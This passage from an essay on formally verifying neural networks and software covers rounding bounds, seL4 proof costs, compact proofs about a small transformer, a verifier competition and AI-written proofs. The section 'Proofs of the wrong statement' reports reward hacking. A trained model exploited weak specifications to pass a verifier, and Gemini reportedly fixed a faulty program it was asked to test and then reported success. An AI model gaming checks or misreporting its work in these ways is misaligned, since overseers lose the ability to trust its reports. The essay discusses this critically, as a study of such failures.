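The proof still has to account for rounding and overflow. Multiplication produces extra digits that the program must round away, and the rounding errors build up from layer to layer. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) derives a bound on the error of each neuron. Numbers can also overflow, meaning they leave the allowed range, and many programs then clamp them to the nearest limit. Clamping makes the result depend on the order of operations again. If values must stay between −128 and 127, then 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 when the program adds first, because it clamps 200 to 127, but 100 when it subtracts first.

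In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) calculate limits on the error from both rounding and clamping. They track how the values in a network depend on one another instead of giving each value a separate range. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, their limits were 70% to 85% narrower than those of an earlier method for the two smallest input regions they tried. Narrower limits give a smaller d, which lets more proofs carry over to the running network.

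These limits apply only if the chip rounds and clamps numbers as the analysis assumes. Whole-number arithmetic makes this easier to check, because a test can require two programs to give exactly the same results. But converting a network to fixed-point numbers can reduce its accuracy.

### The record of verified software

Proofs about conventional software have a longer record of being tested on real machines. CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language whose developers proved that compiled programs behave as their source code requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The few they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. One arose because CompCert's description of a chip left out the limit on the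 size of a number inside an instruction. After about six years of processor time, they had found no program that the version of CompCert then current compiled incorrectly.

In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. They found none in the verified protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate. Most of the bugs occurred where verified code interacted with unverified code, for instance because the proof relied on a false assumption about how the operating system handles files or messages.

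This agrees with the findings on seL4 and lean-zip, whose known bugs are also outside the verified code. The properties proved about conventional software have mostly held in practice, and testers can use the proofs to decide where to look for the remaining bugs. This record is less reassuring for a proof about a real-number network, because such a proof leaves unverified the arithmetic that the running network uses in every layer.

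Bentley's proof of binary search also ignored the machine's arithmetic. No margin could have covered the resulting error, because a 32-bit sum that wraps round is wrong by about four billion. Rounding errors are usually far smaller, so a proof about a network can often still hold when the network runs, provided someone calculates d and the verified margin is larger.

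## What proofs cost now that AI systems can write them

Whether a proof is worth producing depends partly on how much labour and computation it takes. Proofs about conventional software have mostly required expert labour, and AI systems can now do some of that work. For a trained network, much of the work is computation, which AI help reduces much less.

### The effort behind seL4

*Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built the seL4 kernel, gives figures for the kernel's first complete proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. People wrote the 200,000 lines of proof by hand, about 27 for each verified line of C, and a proof assistant checked them.

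The whole project took about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design and a lot of new research and tools. About 12 of those person-years went into verifying the kernel itself. The group thought it could repeat the project in under ten person-years. Conventional certification to a high security level would have given less assurance and, by an industry rule of thumb, cost about $8.7 million, or $1,000 a line.

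Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the main verification began, and the verification found another 144. This suggests that proofs expose many bugs people would otherwise miss, but it doesn't show what the same effort spent on testing would have found.

In *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), microkerneldude, one of seL4's developers, estimated that verified code still cost two to three times as much as ordinary software, and attributed the difference mainly to manual labour. If that is right, an AI that writes proofs removes the largest part of the extra cost.

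### Short proofs about a small transformer

Dougherty's main evidence against proofs about trained networks comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 copies of a one-layer transformer to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They then tried to prove, using as little computation as possible, that each network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all possible inputs.

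Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that some calculation C never overstates the accuracy, whatever the weights θ are:

C(θ) ≤ accuracy(θ)

The second part is a record of running that calculation on one particular network. This record makes up nearly all of a proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure the length by counting arithmetic operations.

The simplest calculation tries all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but every extra number in the input multiplies the count by 64. The shorter proofs rely on knowing how the network works. It gives each number about 3.4 times the attention weight of the number one below it, so 21 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 20. It then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

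For a network of this design, Gross and colleagues prove that mixed inputs are no harder than certain simpler ones. To show that the network handles 50, 3, 17, 8, one need only check inputs that keep the largest number and the last number and fill the other places more uniformly, such as 50, 3, 3, 8 and 50, 17, 17, 8. The calculation then covers combinations of three numbers instead of four. An even shorter proof groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

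| Calculation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick in the last row shows why understanding a network can improve a proof without lengthening it. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10y to a score and another contributes −10y + z, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The total is z, which is never below 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately adds 0 and −10, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can split it into its average over z, which is −10y + ½, and a remainder that is at worst −½. The first part plus this average is ½, so the total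 is guaranteed to be at least ½ − ½ = 0, which is the true minimum.

Knowledge of this kind does not cover small irregularities in the network's weights that follow no pattern. Ignoring these irregularities causes only tiny errors, but a proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Some of their short proofs guarantee only about 0.0003% accuracy for networks that are almost always right.

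### Two readings of the result

The growth in computation, Dougherty's reason for calling this roughly a negative result, may not be decisive on its own. The table's second calculation takes a number of operations that grows as v³k², where v is the number of different tokens and k is the input length. By a rough extrapolation, it would need about 10²² operations for a one-layer network with 100,000 different tokens and inputs 1,000 tokens long, which is fewer than developers use to train a large language model.

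Compounding errors are a more serious problem because large models have many layers. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, but these estimates don't rule out rare failures.

Gross and colleagues interpret their results more hopefully than Dougherty does. They present the work as preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it, and that a tighter bound indicates a more faithful explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also treats the method as useful mainly for judging explanations of networks. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the task was a toy problem and that the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the networks. Even a perfect version of their theorem would be about average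 accuracy, so it wouldn't show which inputs the network gets wrong.

### The largest networks in the verification competition

Most work on verifying trained networks addresses a narrower question, such as whether small changes to one image can change how a classifier labels it. Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual contest, most recently in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

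The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and some of the problems involving it allowed only one pixel to change. Two transformer-based image classifiers had 68,000 to 76,000 weights each. Their designers had made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Other problems were about aircraft collision avoidance, the stability of a drone's controller, and limits on power flow in an electricity grid.

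Small networks partly explain the high success rate. Nearly a third of the problems came from one set about sentence classifiers with roughly 4,000 weights. These networks recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into a short list of numbers, and the proofs don't cover that step.

Making a network verifiable can also lower its accuracy, because developers may have to train it specially. One classifier in the contest, trained this way, got 57% of its test images right, but the verifier could guarantee the answer under small changes to the image for only 35%.

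AI has reduced the labour of building verifiers. Two developers built vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. But they usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false claim of safety only if another verifier finds a counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to supply proofs that other programs can check.

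### Programs that AI systems write and prove

For conventional code, an AI can write both the program and its proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested this with commercially available language models in *A benchmark for vericoding*. Each model was given a formal specification and had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. If the proof checker rejected the result, the model was given the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in total.

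| Language | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,166 | 44% |
| Lean | 6,368 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass routine logical steps to an automatic solver, whereas Lean leaves more of the proof to its author but can express more kinds of mathematics. The table probably exaggerates the difference between the languages, because nearly two thirds of the Lean tasks came from a collection that wasn't used for the other languages, and some of those tasks required several functions to work together. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate on an easier job, proving existing Dafny programs correct, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, though the higher figure seems to combine the successes of several models.

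Most of these tasks involve a single function. Tan (2026) also tried larger ones in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. His system breaks a Lean proof into smaller goals, attempts each one, and uses the checker's error messages to repair failures. On a small pilot set, it raised the success rate from 46% to 69% without changing the underlying model. On a harder collection, it solved 7 of 42 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Results were weak on tasks from a real cryptography library, where a proof depends on many other parts of the code.

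In mathematics, AI systems have improved faster. Bursuc and colleagues report that in August 2025 Seed-Prover solved just over half of PutnamBench, a collection of formal problems from a university mathematics competition. Tan reports that its successor solved nearly 88%. He also cites Aristotle, which has proved long-open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and written the proofs in Lean. Finding such proofs can take a lot of computation. Goedel-Prover generated up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems.

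Despite the weak results on the cryptography library, AI can verify whole programs, at least when they are written in Lean from the start. The ten agents that produced lean-zip did this in 2026. Proving an existing program correct is harder if nobody wrote it with proofs in mind.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Tan also studied how a weak specification can make an AI look better than it is. He trained a language model to write verified Dafny programs and rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted one. Its success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but he found that the model was exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

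Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model try each remaining one several times. This time its success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs differed in more than the specifications, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure the cheating exactly. But the first run is an example of an error in the objective, which more training makes worse. Bursuc and colleagues had also found a few specifications with trivial solutions in their collection, even after another AI had screened it.

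In 2026 some experienced proof engineers warned that people who expect proofs to guarantee good AI-written code are overlooking ways a proof can mislead. A person can define a concept wrongly, so that the theorem is true for an uninteresting reason. An AI can also prove something about a different program from the one in use. The engineers once gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini fixed the program, ran the test on the fixed version, and reported success. A model asked to produce a proof might also add a convenient axiom or exploit a flaw in the proof assistant.

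The best reply came from a Lean user who writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. Any mistakes in them are then his own and, he hopes, random, whereas a model could introduce mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove. He also checks AI-written proofs for code that could change what a statement means. Lean now has a checking tool designed to withstand malicious proofs. These precautions work well against cheating and take little effort if the statement is short. They don't prevent honest mistakes in the statement, and some statements are hard to write. Tan describes a project in which expert mathematicians needed a month just to state one important theorem in Lean.

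The engineers who gave the warning are themselves working on AI-written proofs for AI security. They think the most important task is helping people work out and check what they want to specify.

### Which views cheaper proofs support

Making proofs easier to write helps most with the proposal to verify outputs and surrounding software, which may need a new proof for every action an AI takes. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, Tegmark says a program to check such proofs needs only about 300 lines of Python. He also conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they have learned into verified programs, which he proposes as replacements for the networks. The success rates so far don't test this conjecture, because they come from tasks that already had a formal specification.

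AI proof-writing also strengthens Selsam and colleagues' case for proving training code correct. Many specifications for such code are short and mathematical, such as the requirement that splitting a batch must not change the update. If an AI can write the proof, it may be worth having even when the bug it rules out would lower accuracy by only half a point. The alternative is testing, and AI systems can also write tests with little effort.

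Making proofs easier to write doesn't affect Shah's main claim. The work on trained networks gives his view some support, because proofs about large models are still infeasible. AI could help with those proofs by finding better explanations of how a network works, but it can't shorten a proof if no short explanation exists.

For conventional software, the remaining obstacles mostly concern what to prove. Someone still has to decide what the program should do, describe any part of the physical world that matters, and make sure that the proof applies to the machine that runs the program. AI-written proofs could even make mistakes in specifications harder to notice. Certigrad's developers discovered the missing conditions in their specification because they were working on the proof themselves. When an AI writes the proof, people lose that chance to notice that a specification is too weak.
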